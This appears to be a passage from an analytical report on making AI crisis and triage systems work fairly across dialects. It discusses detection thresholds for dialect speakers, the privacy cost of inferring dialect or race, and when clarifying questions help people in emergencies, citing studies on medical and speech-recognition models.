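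In the Lebanese results, the best Arabic and English models ranked high-risk calls about equally well (91% and 93%), but the Arabic model recognised only 67% of them, compared with 89% for the English model. A lower threshold might have let the Arabic model catch more of these callers with a modest increase in false alarms. One of the classifiers that flagged every caller ranked them barely better than chance (55%), so no threshold would make it useful.

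A service could lower the threshold for all users so that it doesn't have to identify dialects. In the example, lowering it by 1 point would raise recall for dialect speakers to 90% if the only problem were that their scores are too low. But false alarms among standard speakers would rise from 4% to 24%.

Using a lower threshold only for dialect means inferring how a person speaks, which can come close to inferring race. Dorn and colleagues' dialect score for each tweet had a correlation of 0.68 with the share of African Americans in its author's neighbourhood. They point out that not all Black Americans use the dialect and that some other people do, so race would be a poor basis for choosing the threshold. Many users would object to a health service recording their presumed ethnicity, even to protect them.

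Inferring a person's language variety may also fail when they most need help, because a plea for help can be too short to reveal it. Dorn and colleagues excluded tweets of five or fewer tokens because texts that short contain too little evidence of dialect or emotion. People may also change variety partway through a conversation.

These are strong objections, but a shared threshold is not neutral either if the developer chose it using messages in the standard variety. Setting thresholds by script is easier, since software can detect Latin letters without guessing anything about the writer. A service can also let users choose their language and variety. In either case, the developer needs enough examples of emergencies in each variety to set the threshold, because with only 18 high-risk calls, one call changes recall by more than five percentage points.

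### Asking a clarifying question

A model can ask a question such as "Is she breathing normally?" without guessing about anyone's identity, and the question does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. Asking also lets the user correct a misunderstanding.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. *MedClarify* (2026) reports that leaving out key information increased models' diagnostic errors by up to 10 to 15 percentage points, and that questions tailored to the case improved accuracy. Its system chooses the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis.

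That is a sensible rule for diagnosis but could be a poor one for emergencies. Suppose two harmless conditions each have a 49% probability and a fatal one has a 2% probability. A question that distinguishes between the two harmless conditions removes about one bit of uncertainty, while a question that settles whether the patient has the fatal condition removes only 0.14 bits. A safety system should still ask about the fatal condition first.

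Models may also ask about the wrong subject. *ELICITED* (2026) found that several strong models used a larger share of their questions to ask about symptom details than other models did. A woman who mentions only her swollen calf might have to answer several questions about it before the model asks about her breathing.

A follow-up question can reduce missed cases only if the answer changes the decision. When Srirag and colleagues tested triage models, later answers made almost no difference to the ratings. The triage scale may encourage this, because it bases the most urgent levels on the main complaint and the first vital signs, before the nurse asks about the patient's history.

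A speech recognition system built by Parashar and colleagues asks speakers to repeat words it probably misheard. In meeting recordings, this removed 16% to 23% of word errors, with interruptions working out to about five a minute. The researchers simulated the replies, so no real speakers were interrupted. They warn that people with under-represented accents may be interrupted more often, but they did not measure this.

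Repetition may also help those people less. The system learns to flag errors that a clearer recording would correct. If an error comes from a speaker's accent and not just a noisy line, the recogniser may make it again when she repeats herself. A question she can answer with "yes", "no" or a button press is safer.

The main danger of asking a question is that a person in crisis stops replying. These studies used recordings or simulated patients, so they cannot measure how often that happens. Suppose a system would help 60% of endangered users if it asked nothing, and 90% of those who answered if it asked a question. Asking would help more people only if fewer than a third left without answering.

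The system can reduce that risk by giving advice before it asks a question, so that a mother who closes the chat without answering has at least read the advice. For example, it could write, "If she is hard to wake, go to hospital now. Is she breathing normally?"
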